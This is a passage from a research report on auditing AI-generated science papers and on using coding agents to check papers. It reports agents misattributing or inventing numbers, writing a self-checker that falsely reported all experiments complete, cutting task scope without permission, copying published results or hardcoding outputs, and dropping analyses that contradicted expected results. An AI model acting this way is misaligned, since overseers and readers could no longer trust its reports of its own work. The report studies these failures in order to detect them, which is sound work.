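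A language model from a different company ranks the papers by comparing them in pairs, without being told which ones AI wrote. The competition includes articles from leading economics journals. The model judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, in case it favours the paper it reads first. At launch, AI papers won 3.5% of their matches against human papers. In Zampa's data from April, the average Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess, was 1743 for human papers and 1263 for AI papers. By the usual Elo formula, a paper 480 points behind its opponent would win about 6% of the time.

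*Project APE* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI research systems, quotes the project's warning that its papers "should not be used for evidence-based policy making" because none has been peer reviewed.

The papers rely heavily on one method, *difference-in-differences*. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI One-Shot Papers*, looked at 592 of them and found that 64% were self-described difference-in-differences studies or event studies, a closely related design. The method compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. It gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Nearly 74% of the APE papers mentioned the method at least three times, compared with about 35% of working papers in a leading economics series. Goldsmith-Pinkham worries that the method looks mechanical but takes careful judgment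 to use well. If the agent is bad at judging whether the two groups are comparable, most of the archive could share that weakness.

Another worry is *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The economist Scott Cunningham examined 651 APE papers, and Digital Humanities Now shared his analysis in April in *Claude Code 35*. He claimed to have found p-hacking but later retracted the claim because the result was an artefact of rounding, according to *Scott's Mixtape*, Personal Learnings' digest of his newsletter.

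Rounding could distort such an analysis. Tests for p-hacking check for a suspicious number of results just past the significance threshold, where an estimate is about 1.96 times its standard error. If a paper prints an estimate of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.02, the ratio appears to be 2, but before rounding it could have been anywhere from 1.4 to 3. Many results like this would create a false cluster just above the threshold.

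The retraction leaves open whether APE's agents p-hack, but agents can do so when nudged. Personal Learnings describes another of Cunningham's experiments, in which he gave 300 agents data on the minimum wage and primed some to expect a particular effect on jobs. Those primed to expect a negative effect switched to analyses that produced more negative estimates. This is a reason to check an agent's instructions as well as its output.

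The quality of the papers may also depend on how familiar the topic is. Zampa compared the abstract of each APE paper with 1.67 million other economics abstracts to measure how crowded the research around it was. AI papers scored 45 Elo points higher for each standard deviation increase in crowding (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). That would raise a paper's chance of beating an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to 56%. For human papers the difference was 11 points, which could easily be due to chance.

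Zampa suggests that AI agents do better research when they have many earlier examples to follow. The AI judge might instead prefer familiar topics, but then it would presumably favour human papers on those topics too. That is hard to check with only 41 human papers. The gap between the AI and human results was statistically significant on one rating scale but not on the other, Elo. If Zampa is right, an audit that mostly sampled well-studied topics would make the archive look better than it is.

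### Four theories for each stock signal

In finance, Novy-Marx and Velikov searched company accounts for signals that predict which stocks will do well, then had a language model write papers about them. Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work* reports that the published version of their study has 95 signals and 380 papers, which took about 12 hours to produce. The AI had a smaller role than in FARS or APE, because the two economists designed the statistical tests and ran them with conventional software. The language model named the signals, proposed explanations and wrote the text.

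In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) describe the search in an earlier version, which had 96 signals and 288 papers. They started with 31,460 combinations of accounting figures and removed duplicates and signals with too little data, which left 17,074. Of these, 7,102 predicted returns significantly in the first test, and 183 survived stricter tests, including one that adjusted for well-known sources of stock returns. The final 96 also held up against closely related signals from earlier research.

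A search this large will turn up some signals that worked only by luck. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite research in which mined signals kept only about half of their predictive power in new data. Signals from peer-reviewed papers did about equally well.

For each signal, the software produced one report with all the statistics, and the language model turned it into four papers with different theories. According to a summary on Velikov's website, also called *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, one theory is that investors are slow to absorb information, one is based on how firms produce, one is based on how people consume, and the model could choose any explanation for the fourth. All four theories came after the results, a practice called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), but the papers read as if the theory had come first. Some papers in the earlier version cited works that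 do not exist.

Testing one of these signals on new stock returns would check the data result in all four papers, so 95 replications would cover the whole archive. But they would not test the theories. If a signal still predicts returns, the four theories offered to explain it remain as plausible as before. If those theories exclude one another, at least three are wrong, however well the signal replicates.

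Testing a theory requires a prediction that competing theories do not share. For instance, if investors are slow to absorb information, the signal should work better for companies that few analysts follow. A replication rate for this archive would mean little unless readers knew whether it covered the data results or the explanations, because the results could all be right while most of the explanations are wrong.

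### What 100 related papers are worth

Statisticians use the *design effect* to work out how much information is lost when observations come in groups. Suppose papers come in groups of *m*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the results of checking two papers from the same group. At *ρ* = 0, one paper's result tells us nothing about the others in its group. At *ρ* = 1, all the papers in a group pass or fail together. The design effect is

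1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

The formula comes from the variance of a group's total, to which each paper adds its own variance plus a covariance *ρ* times as large with each of the other *m* − 1 papers. Dividing the number of papers by the design effect gives the number of independent papers that would be equally informative.

Suppose 100 finance papers fall into 25 groups of four, with each group covering one signal. Papers in a group share their data result but can each contain separate writing errors, so suppose *ρ* is 0.9. The design effect is then 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7, and the 100 papers provide as much information as about 27 independent ones. If half of them fail, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points instead of 10. If 60 such papers all pass, we can only be confident that the failure rate is below about one in six. With 60 independent papers, the limit would be 5%.

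The loss is much greater if all 100 papers belong to one group:

| Correlation within a group | Worth of 100 papers in groups of four | Worth of 100 papers in one group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 77 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 25 | 1 |

An auditor who wants to estimate the failure rate within the finance archive can draw 100 of its 380 papers individually at random, and the usual margin of error will hold. Her estimate will be less precise if she draws whole groups of four papers that share a signal, or if she wants to generalise from the archive to AI papers made by other systems.

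In that last case, the whole archive counts as one group, and its papers can never give more information than 1/*ρ* independent ones, however many there are. In the FabScore audit, the share of papers with a fabricated claim ranged from 10% to 50% across the three AI systems compared, which implies a *ρ* of roughly 0.16. At that value, all 166 FARS papers would give only as much information as about six independent AI papers. Three systems are too few for a precise estimate, but whatever the exact value, checking a few papers from each of many systems is a better way to learn about AI papers in general than checking many papers from one.

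The correlation also depends on the type of fault. Personal Learnings describes a test in which Cunningham had 15 separate agents analyse the same data on a Brazilian health programme. They all chose the same basic design, including which places to use for comparison, but chose different control variables. An error in the shared design would therefore have made every analysis wrong, while a bad choice of control variables would have affected only some.

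### Tracing a shared fault

A shared process also makes some faults easier to correct. If an archive's code is public, an economist who finds a mistake in one paper can search all the others for it, whereas she usually can't tell who else has made a mistake she finds in a colleague's code.

Cunningham found a fault of this kind in ordinary statistical software. He ran the same difference-in-differences method on the same data with six packages and got estimates from 0 to 2.38, depending on how each package handled the control variables. An APE paper that used one of the unreliable packages might look sound. But once somebody knows about the problem, they could search the code to find every paper that used the package, and the agents could rerun the analyses with a better one.

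FARS's agents also consult a shared library of code examples and advice on research tools. An error in one example could spread to many projects, but the stored code should help auditors find which projects it affected. In the finance archive, a mistake in the program that writes the statistical reports would affect all 380 papers, but Novy-Marx and Velikov could fix the program and regenerate them all.

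One check can therefore catch far more faults than coverage times detection rate would predict, if somebody then looks for the same fault across the archive. But a mistake that the checkers don't recognise can remain in every paper, and a larger sample won't help.

Tracing also requires records of the work left out of the paper. In the minimum-wage experiment, Cunningham saw in the agents' session logs that they had dropped analyses that contradicted the result they expected. A reader of the finished papers would not have known this. FARS keeps extensive records, and other researchers have begun to study its archive as a whole. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) used the first 103 FARS papers and their machine-written reviews to develop visual tools for overseeing systems like FARS.

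Nobody appears to have replicated a random sample of papers from any of the three archives. The FARS reviewers chose which papers to check and compared them with existing records, without collecting new data. Project APE only tests whether its own results reproduce. At launch, the project planned to have people evaluate a sample of 1,000 papers, but an evaluation by readers would not be a replication either.

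Cost should not be the main obstacle to replicating a sample of FARS projects. Rerunning 30 randomly chosen projects from scratch would cost at most about $34,000 in computing at the original price, and less if the idea generation and writing were skipped. Experts would still have to check the results, and a proper replication would also use new datasets.

New data for testing the finance papers arrive every month. The original search used returns up to December 2023, so about three years of new returns are now available. Three years is too short to test most signals individually. If a signal's average return was three standard errors above zero over 30 years, it would be expected to be only about one standard error above zero over three years, even if the signal still worked equally well. An auditor could still estimate how well the signals have worked on average since 2023, or test them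 on stocks in other countries.

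## Checking AI research against its own records: Into the Unknown and Kosmos

An AI system that does its research on a computer can save every program it runs and every result it gets. An auditor can then check a paper against those records without collecting new data. This check can show whether the work took place as described, but it cannot show that a finding is true.

Into the Unknown, a benchmark published in October 2026, applied such a check to 135 papers by nine AI agents. An earlier evaluation of Kosmos, an AI scientist built by the company Edison Scientific, checked individual statements instead of whole papers.

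### Fifteen questions from working scientists

When an AI system chooses its own question, a weak paper may reflect a poor idea or poor work. To separate the two in *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) took their questions from ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions that a good answer must meet. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of these follow-ups. One question is how much hardware noise a certain quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. All 15 need only computation. They are not a random sample of open questions, because the team chose papers partly by which authors it could recruit.

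An AI model turned the proposals into detailed instructions and grading criteria, to which the scientists made 112 edits. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions. It had no time limit, and the team restarted it up to five times to review its own work, stopping once the agent judged the work complete. The agent had to submit a paper, its code and its logs, which then faced three gates:

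1. *Integrity*: the paper describes the work truthfully, and its numbers can be traced to the logs.
2. *Completeness*: the agent has supplied every required file and part of the paper.
3. *Sufficiency*: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

A paper passed a gate only if it met every criterion for that gate. Of the 135 papers, 21 passed the integrity gate, one passed the completeness gate and none passed the sufficiency gate. If meeting 90% of the criteria had been enough, 31 would have passed on integrity, 15 on completeness and 12 on sufficiency.

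OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity gate on 11 of its 15 papers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed it.

Among the 114 papers that failed on integrity, 90 did not match their code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hardcoded values as results, whereas simulated and hardcoded values were the largest cause of fabrication in the FabScore audit, which covered mostly older systems. Some failures were small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine. Lee and colleagues had no human-written papers for comparison. The 67% rate of mismatches between paper and code is close to the 69% that the ReproBridge audit found among leading ICML papers,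 though the standards differed.

### An AI judge that was also a contestant

GPT-6 Astra, the most successful contestant, also graded all the papers. It graded each one four times, and a paper was counted as meeting a criterion only if it did so in at least three gradings. The verdicts were fairly stable. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of the benchmark's published records, found that the integrity verdict changed between gradings for only 11 of the 135 papers. This consistency doesn't rule out bias, because a biased grader could make the same error every time.

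Lee and colleagues compared the judge with the scientists who set the questions. Each scientist read three anonymous papers, by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the team split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms. The judge agreed with all 41 comments about whether a paper had achieved its goal. It agreed with 104 of the 133 weaknesses that the scientists would have raised as peer reviewers, but only 35 of the 73 criticisms of scientific quality and impact.

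This is good evidence that the judge notices most of what experts dislike, but weaker evidence that it is fair, because a judge that was too harsh would also have agreed with most criticisms. The scientists were not asked to check the papers against the logs, so comparing the judge with them does not directly test the figure of 114 integrity failures.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, which was also a contestant, regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, and the two judges agreed on 22 of the 30. The number of integrity failures therefore depends heavily on the judge. If the same pattern held for all 135 papers, there would be about 84 failures instead of 114.

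The ranking looks more reliable, because both judges found the fewest integrity faults in the OpenAI agents' papers and the most in those by agents using openly available models. Claude was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra towards all three groups of agents, and the gap was widest for Anthropic's own. That could be a sign of favouritism, but with 30 papers it could also be due to chance.

### Real numbers from the wrong place

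Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and set aside 45 that were not results, such as experimental settings. Of the 211 results, 158 had a proper source in the agent's files, 47 were real values from the wrong source, and for 6 no source could be found. After correcting for how they chose the numbers, they estimated that 81% of unsupported results were real values from the wrong source. Their figures imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all results were unsupported, so about one in four or five results was a real value from the wrong source.

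One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but that score belonged to the method it was meant to improve on. Others reported a standard deviation as an average error, or a single run as the mean of three. FabScore would count many such errors as fabrication because the paper doesn't match the records. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use "fabrication" only for numbers that no experiment produced. They don't apply it even to the six without a source, since an agent may have computed a value and not saved it.

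An auditor who looks only for invented numbers will miss misattributed ones. In the labelled samples, a test that searched the agent's files for each reported number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results, because large experiments produce so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also checks what a number refers to. It works in three steps:

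1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label each entry. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(*a* × *b*), where *a* is the number of different words around the reported number and *b* is the number in the two sets combined.
3. It repeats the search with ten false values close to the real one. If the paper says 0.8749, for instance, it tries 0.8747 and 0.8751.

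The program certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and no false value scores as high. Suppose a sentence has eight different words, an entry's label has three, and they share two. The combined set has nine words, so the score is 2/√(8 × 9), or about 0.24, which is above the minimum. In one real case, the program matched an entropy of 0.8749 to an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". In another, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a setting, so the program did not certify it.

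The program certified 85 results in the labelled samples, and 78 of them had the right source. But it certified only about a third of the properly sourced results, and most of the results it left uncertified were properly sourced. A missing certificate is therefore a reason for a person to check the result, not evidence of misconduct. A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the properly sourced results, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. In the part of the sample reserved for testing, the program and the model both approved 52 results, of which 51 were properly sourced.

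The program is also a check on the AI judge, because it uses no language model and so can't be biased towards one. The table compares the program's results for 99 papers with the judge's verdicts on all 135.

| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Papers that met all of them | Numbers certified by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 of 15 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 of 15 | 14% |
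| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 of 15 | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 of 15 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 of 15 | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 0 of 15 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 of 15 | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 of 15 | 17% |
| GLM 5.3 | 54.4% | 0 of 15 | 17% |

The two OpenAI agents also score highest on the program's measure, so GPT-6 Astra's high score is unlikely to come only from grading itself generously. However, the program finished checking only four of its papers.

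Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the judge but had few numbers certified. For each paper, the judge applied only two or three criteria about where the numbers came from, while the program examined about 150 numbers in each of this agent's papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the agent reported its main results correctly and was less careful with the rest, but they would need to label more of its numbers to confirm this.

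### Kosmos, statement by statement

In a run of up to 12 hours, Kosmos repeatedly searches the literature, analyses the data scientists have given it, and proposes new hypotheses. It then writes three or four reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) say in *Kosmos* that an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Every statement in a report links to the code or publication behind it.

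To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to judge them without seeing the original code or citations. In their instructions, they told the experts that the statements were a random sample, but they describe the three reports only as "representative" and don't explain how they chose those reports. Overall accuracy was 79.4%. The table's counts for each kind of statement are calculated from the published percentages.

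| Kind of statement | Number | Accurate | What the experts checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% | Whether their own analysis of the same data agreed |
| Literature | 28 | 82.1% | Whether published research supported it |
| Interpretation | 19 | 57.9% | Whether it followed reasonably from the rest of the report |
| All | 102 | 79.4% | |

None of these checks is a replication. The data-analysis check is closest to a robustness check, because the experts wrote their own code for the same data. In one case, an expert found that Kosmos seemed to have mixed up the values for some mice, which made a weak correlation look strong. Interpretations did worst, even though their check was easier to pass in one respect, since the experts had to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant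 results with scientifically valuable ones.

If the 102 statements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for overall accuracy would run from about 71% to 86%. But they came from three reports, with an average of 34 from each. Even a correlation of 0.1 between statements in the same report would make the sample equivalent to about 24 independent statements (a design effect of 4.3). The figure for interpretations is even less certain because it is based on 19 statements.

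### Choosing what to count

A reader may want to know whether one number in a paper is right, whether its main conclusion is right, or whether everything in it is right, and the answers can be very different. If each of *n* statements is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, they are all right with probability *p*ⁿ. A report with 20 such statements, each right with probability 0.8, would contain four errors on average, and the chance that it contained none would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

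Kosmos's reports present their findings as "discovery narratives" of about 25 claims each. The 79.4% accuracy of single statements isn't enough to work out how many narratives are free of errors, because errors may cluster. If errors were independent, only about 0.3% of narratives would be free of them. If every narrative were either entirely right or entirely wrong, 79.4% would be.

Into the Unknown shows some clustering of failures in the same papers. The judge applied about 18 integrity criteria to each paper, and the papers met 80% of them overall. If the failures were independent, only about three of the 135 papers would have met every criterion, but 21 did, and 17 of those came from the two OpenAI agents. The other 84% of papers failed at least one criterion, so the same audit can accurately be reported with either the 80% or the 84% figure.

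The unit also affects how an auditor should spend her time. If she checks one statement from each of 100 reports, she gets a good estimate of how many statements are wrong, but learns little about how many reports are free of errors. Checking all 25 statements in four reports shows how errors cluster, but only in those four. Checking a few statements per report often misses faulty reports. If five of a report's 25 statements are wrong, a random check of three will miss all five about half the time. If only one is wrong, the check will miss it 88% of the time.

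Some errors also matter more than others, since a report can have 24 correct statements and a wrong conclusion. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) therefore tested whole findings. They took three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about how cells and tumours respond to radiation, and compared each with the results from randomly chosen genes on the same data.

Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps protect against cancer. Across four cell types, the correlation was weak and in the wrong direction, and 76% of random gene sets showed a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat judged this finding false. They called a 12-gene test for the return of prostate cancer uncertain, because it ranked patients better than most random gene sets did but did not separate high-risk from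 low-risk patients unusually well.

They judged the third finding well supported. The activity of a gene called CDO1 predicted part of the radiation response in breast cancer cells, with a correlation of 0.70. Only 0.39% of random genes matched that correlation, but that is still about 39 genes in every 10,000. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes in the same data, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, and a test on new cells would be more convincing.

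### Faults that only the logs reveal

A finished paper usually leaves out some of the experiments its author ran. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how AI systems decide which experiments to report. This is the study in which they gave the AI Scientist a dataset with deliberate errors.

In machine learning, researchers should choose a method using training and validation data, and keep the test data for a final, unbiased measurement. Luo and colleagues gave the second version of the AI Scientist five candidate experiments, and altered the test scores so that the one with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The system chose that candidate in 49% of 200 trials. It never did so when the test scores agreed with the training and validation scores. A system that picks results this way will exaggerate its performance,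 but its paper will contain only the winning score, which will match the code.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for this and three other faults. It classified 51% of cases correctly when given only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74% when also given the logs and code.

Logs can also show how an agent concluded that its work was finished. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 randomly chosen runs, and in 58 of them the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four types of model at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the checker reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although four planned ones had never run. In 34 of the 64 runs, an agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall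 or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission.

An auditor can find such faults only if the records exist. The instructions in Into the Unknown required each agent to keep specific files, such as a plan written before the final experiments and a log of each training run, but 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files or records.

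## Using coding agents to check papers: the Institute for Replication trial and ICML 2026

Rerunning working code costs almost nothing, but someone usually has to get the code working first and then compare its output with the paper. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams in Assessing Research*, cite costs of about $365 per study across ten leading economics journals and about $750 per article at the American Economic Association. Coding agents could make such checks cheap enough to cover thousands of papers. In July 2026 more than a thousand volunteers tried using them to check the papers of one machine-learning conference. The value of the resulting verdicts depends on how often an agent fails a sound paper or passes a faulty one.

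### A randomised trial of ChatGPT as a checker

Brodeur works with the Institute for Replication, which coordinates reproductions of social science papers. Between February and November 2024, he and his colleagues held seven one-day events for 288 researchers. They randomly assigned the researchers to 103 teams of about three people, and each team to one of three conditions:

- Human-only teams could not use AI.
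- AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked.
- AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT. They could not read the paper, the data or the code themselves, and could run only code that ChatGPT gave them.

Each team received a paper from a leading journal in economics, political science or psychology and had seven hours to reproduce a few of the main results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks.

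| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Three of the organisers had already reproduced the chosen results with only small fixes, such as changing file paths, so every failure to reproduce them was the team's error. An editor who counted a failed reproduction against the paper would have wrongly penalised 63% of the papers given to AI-led teams and 6% of those given to human-only teams.

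Suppose one paper in ten has irreproducible results, and that a check always fails such papers. If an AI-led team with the trial's success rate fails a paper, the chance that its results are irreproducible is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.63), or about 15%. For a human-only team, the chance is about 65%. But on the same assumptions, every paper that passes is reproducible, so the AI-led team could clear a third of all papers and leave the rest to people. Brodeur and colleagues suggest a similar use, as a first screen where human review would cost too much.

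The organisers included papers with coding errors they already knew about, and the average team missed about 85% of those errors. The published estimates imply detection rates of roughly 22% for human-only teams, 18% for AI-assisted teams and 7% for AI-led teams. A paper may therefore still contain serious mistakes after three researchers have searched it for most of a day.

ChatGPT did not improve the AI-assisted teams' performance on average. They found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the paper's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable, as the human-only teams. The AI-assisted teams may have relied on ChatGPT to notice such errors when it could not. In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said it had sped up their work, but the timings show no speedup.

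The trial is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The teams mainly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could run Python inside ChatGPT, but the events were built around analyses in Stata and R. Participants on AI-led teams described invented lines of reasoning, long rounds of debugging, and material cut off because it was too long for ChatGPT to process. The 37% is also imprecise. It represents 13 of 35 teams and has a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 54%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the teams worked on only 12 different papers.

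### Newer agents without the original code

By 2026, agents were doing well at a harder version of the task. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, took 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had classed as fully reproducible. They withheld the authors' code and tested whether agents could recover the results from the data and a description of the methods:

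1. A language model extracts the methods from the paper, leaves out all the results, and makes blank copies of the tables.
2. A coding agent receives the description, the blank tables and the data. It writes the analysis from scratch and fills in the tables.
3. A program compares each cell with the published one.
4. Another agent compares the new code with the original to find out why the results differ.

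With the three best agents, over 85% of the estimated effects had the same sign as the published ones, and over 70% fell within the original 95% confidence interval. The best agent was GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, an open-source program that lets a model use files and tools. The same model did worse in OpenAI's own program, Codex. Kohler and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenCode's much heavier use of the model, which also made it slower and more expensive. A checker's error rate therefore depends partly on how much its user spends.

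Most mismatches arose because the paper described its methods incompletely or differently from the code. Fewer arose because agents misread or ignored the description. A mismatch in this test therefore usually indicates a real fault in the paper's text, even though the original code produces the published numbers.

In early versions of the test, agents that could see the published results often copied them, so Kohler and colleagues hid the results, checked which files each agent opened, and looked for hardcoded numbers. An agent that has seen the published results needs this kind of supervision, because copying them would make any paper appear to reproduce.

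Agents also seem to do well when they can read the whole paper, but the result is harder to interpret. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to test one claim from each of 180 studies in SCORE, the programme that checked a stratified sample of social science. Claude produced a usable estimate for 169 studies and reached the original conclusion in 80% of them, but its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24%. Part of the shortfall comes from studies whose original data were unavailable, where Claude had to use data from a later replication.

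SCORE also had human reanalyses for 82 of the studies. Claude agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of these, and the human analysts in 83%. This does not show that Claude was more accurate. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that the human analysts could choose their own reasonable methods, while Claude had instructions to test the claim using the paper.

Claude may also have agreed too readily with the published results. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but at only 0.11 with those the human analysts got for the same studies. It matched the published effect size almost as often when it had only the abstract (22%) as when it had the full paper (24%), so it was probably not following the published method closely. It may have chosen a standard analysis for the type of data, or remembered some papers from its training. But telling it to be supportive or sceptical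 changed the match rate by only four percentage points, so it was not simply tailoring its results to please the user.

To settle this, researchers would have to give agents papers with known faults, as in the 2024 trial, because an agent that agreed with every paper would score perfectly on a set of sound ones even though it would never detect a fault.

### When the agent is at fault

An agent may report a result for an experiment that differs from the one in the paper. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 30 long attempts by agents to reproduce machine-learning work. Agents sometimes used less data or training than the paper did and didn't report the change. When part of the work failed, some replaced it with a lookup table that already held the answers. Some ran a method at a scale too small for its claimed advantage to appear, then concluded that the method had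 no advantage.

These shortcuts can make a false claim look true, as a lookup table does, or hide a true effect because the experiment is too small. Suppose a new method answers 82% of questions correctly and an old one answers 80%. If an agent tests each method on a different random set of 200 questions, the new one will score lower nearly three times in ten. With 10,000 questions each, this would almost never happen.

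Yu and colleagues try to prevent such substitutions by fixing the requirements before the agent starts. An agent that runs out of memory might, for instance, shrink its images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64, which changes the experiment. Their system lets the agent process fewer images at a time but not change their size. The system completed 93% of its runs, but Yu and colleagues stress that a program that finishes without an error may still have tested the wrong thing.

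Training can also improve how agents scale experiments down. For *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, an agent has one hour to recreate a figure it can't see, using a seventh of a graphics processor. Few of the original experiments would fit within those limits, so the agent often has to design a smaller one that still tests the claim. Falck and colleagues call this replication, although the agent repeats the paper's own experiment as far as it can.

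Falck and colleagues used 242 of the tasks to train Faraday, a fairly small model that directs a much larger coding agent, GPT-5.5. An AI judge scored each attempt on how well it matched the figure, how well it supported the claim, whether the experiment was faithful to the paper, how it used its computing time, and whether it followed the rules. On the other 68 tasks, which came from a different kind of paper, Faraday beat both GPT-5.5 alone and Claude Opus 4.8 in 60% of cases. Its average score was 8% higher than GPT-5.5's and 6% higher than Claude's. They also found that Faraday was more likely to build the method described in the paper and less likely to hardcode the output.

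Human experts also preferred Faraday's attempts when the judge did, so Faraday's advantage is probably not just a quirk of the judge. But the tasks reward an agent for supporting the paper's claim. They do not measure whether Faraday would notice a wrong claim, which is what an auditor most needs to do.

Agents that only read a paper also make mistakes. *To Err Is Human*, the 2025 study of objective errors in machine-learning papers, used a checker based on GPT-5. 程 (2026) reports in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* that the checker flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. About 83% of the flagged errors were real, and the checker missed about 40% of the real errors.

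If those rates apply to all the papers, the checker raised about 0.8 false alarms per paper, and the true average was about 6.5 errors per paper. If the false alarms also fell on papers at random, a paper with no errors would still have about a 50% chance of being flagged. So the 99.2% figure is a poor measure of how many papers contain an error, although the high average suggests that most do.

### A third of a conference in 19 days

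The largest attempt to check papers with agents ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and alphaXiv, a website for discussing papers, invited people to reproduce the papers accepted at ICML 2026. A participant picked a paper, had a coding agent test its main claims, and published a *logbook* with the code, runs and results. An AI judge then gave a verdict on each claim.

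Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the organisers' own account, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. ICML accepted more than 6,500 papers, according to Paper Digest's *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026), and Alpha-Search's *ICML 2026 Spotlight* (2026) counted 6,636 in the conference's index. The project therefore covered about 34% of accepted papers, far more than in psychology, biomedicine or economics, where a few percent at most is usual. By comparison, the long-running Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge accepted 16 papers for its latest edition, according to *MLRC 2026* (2026).

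| Result | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | About 1,135 | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | About 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

Abid gives a total of 35,908 claims, or 16 per examined paper, but the two leading participants' logbooks contained only five or six claims each. The total probably counts repeated tests of the same claim separately, or includes claims from papers that nobody examined.

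A paper with several claims can easily have at least one verified or falsified. If a paper has five claims and each has an independent 20% chance of being verified, there is a 67% chance that at least one will be. If agents and the judge wrongly falsified 5% of true claims, 23% of papers with five claims would have at least one falsified even if every paper were right. The average paper had about three logbooks, which gave more chances for error, so an even lower error rate could produce the same figure.

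Some of the reported faults were real. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a method that failed only when run for longer than its authors had tried, and a training objective that differed between the theory and the code. In another paper, filler symbols added to make all inputs the same length distorted the evaluation. Several authors confirmed the problems and began making corrections. However, reviewers disproved some of the claimed falsifications.

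Nobody has published the total cost. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants, which comes to $15,000, or about $7 per examined paper. The total was higher because participants also spent their own time and paid for their own agents.

### Choosing papers and scoring points

Because participants chose which papers to check, the results do not show what share of ICML 2026 papers is reproducible. The share of all accepted papers with at least one reproducible claim could be anywhere from 17%, if all the unexamined papers would have failed, to 84%, if all would have succeeded. Participants had good reason to choose papers with working code, experiments that needed little compute, or theorems that an agent could test with a short program. If the organisers had also drawn 100 papers at random and asked several people to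 attempt each, they could have estimated the rate for the whole conference with a small fraction of the effort.

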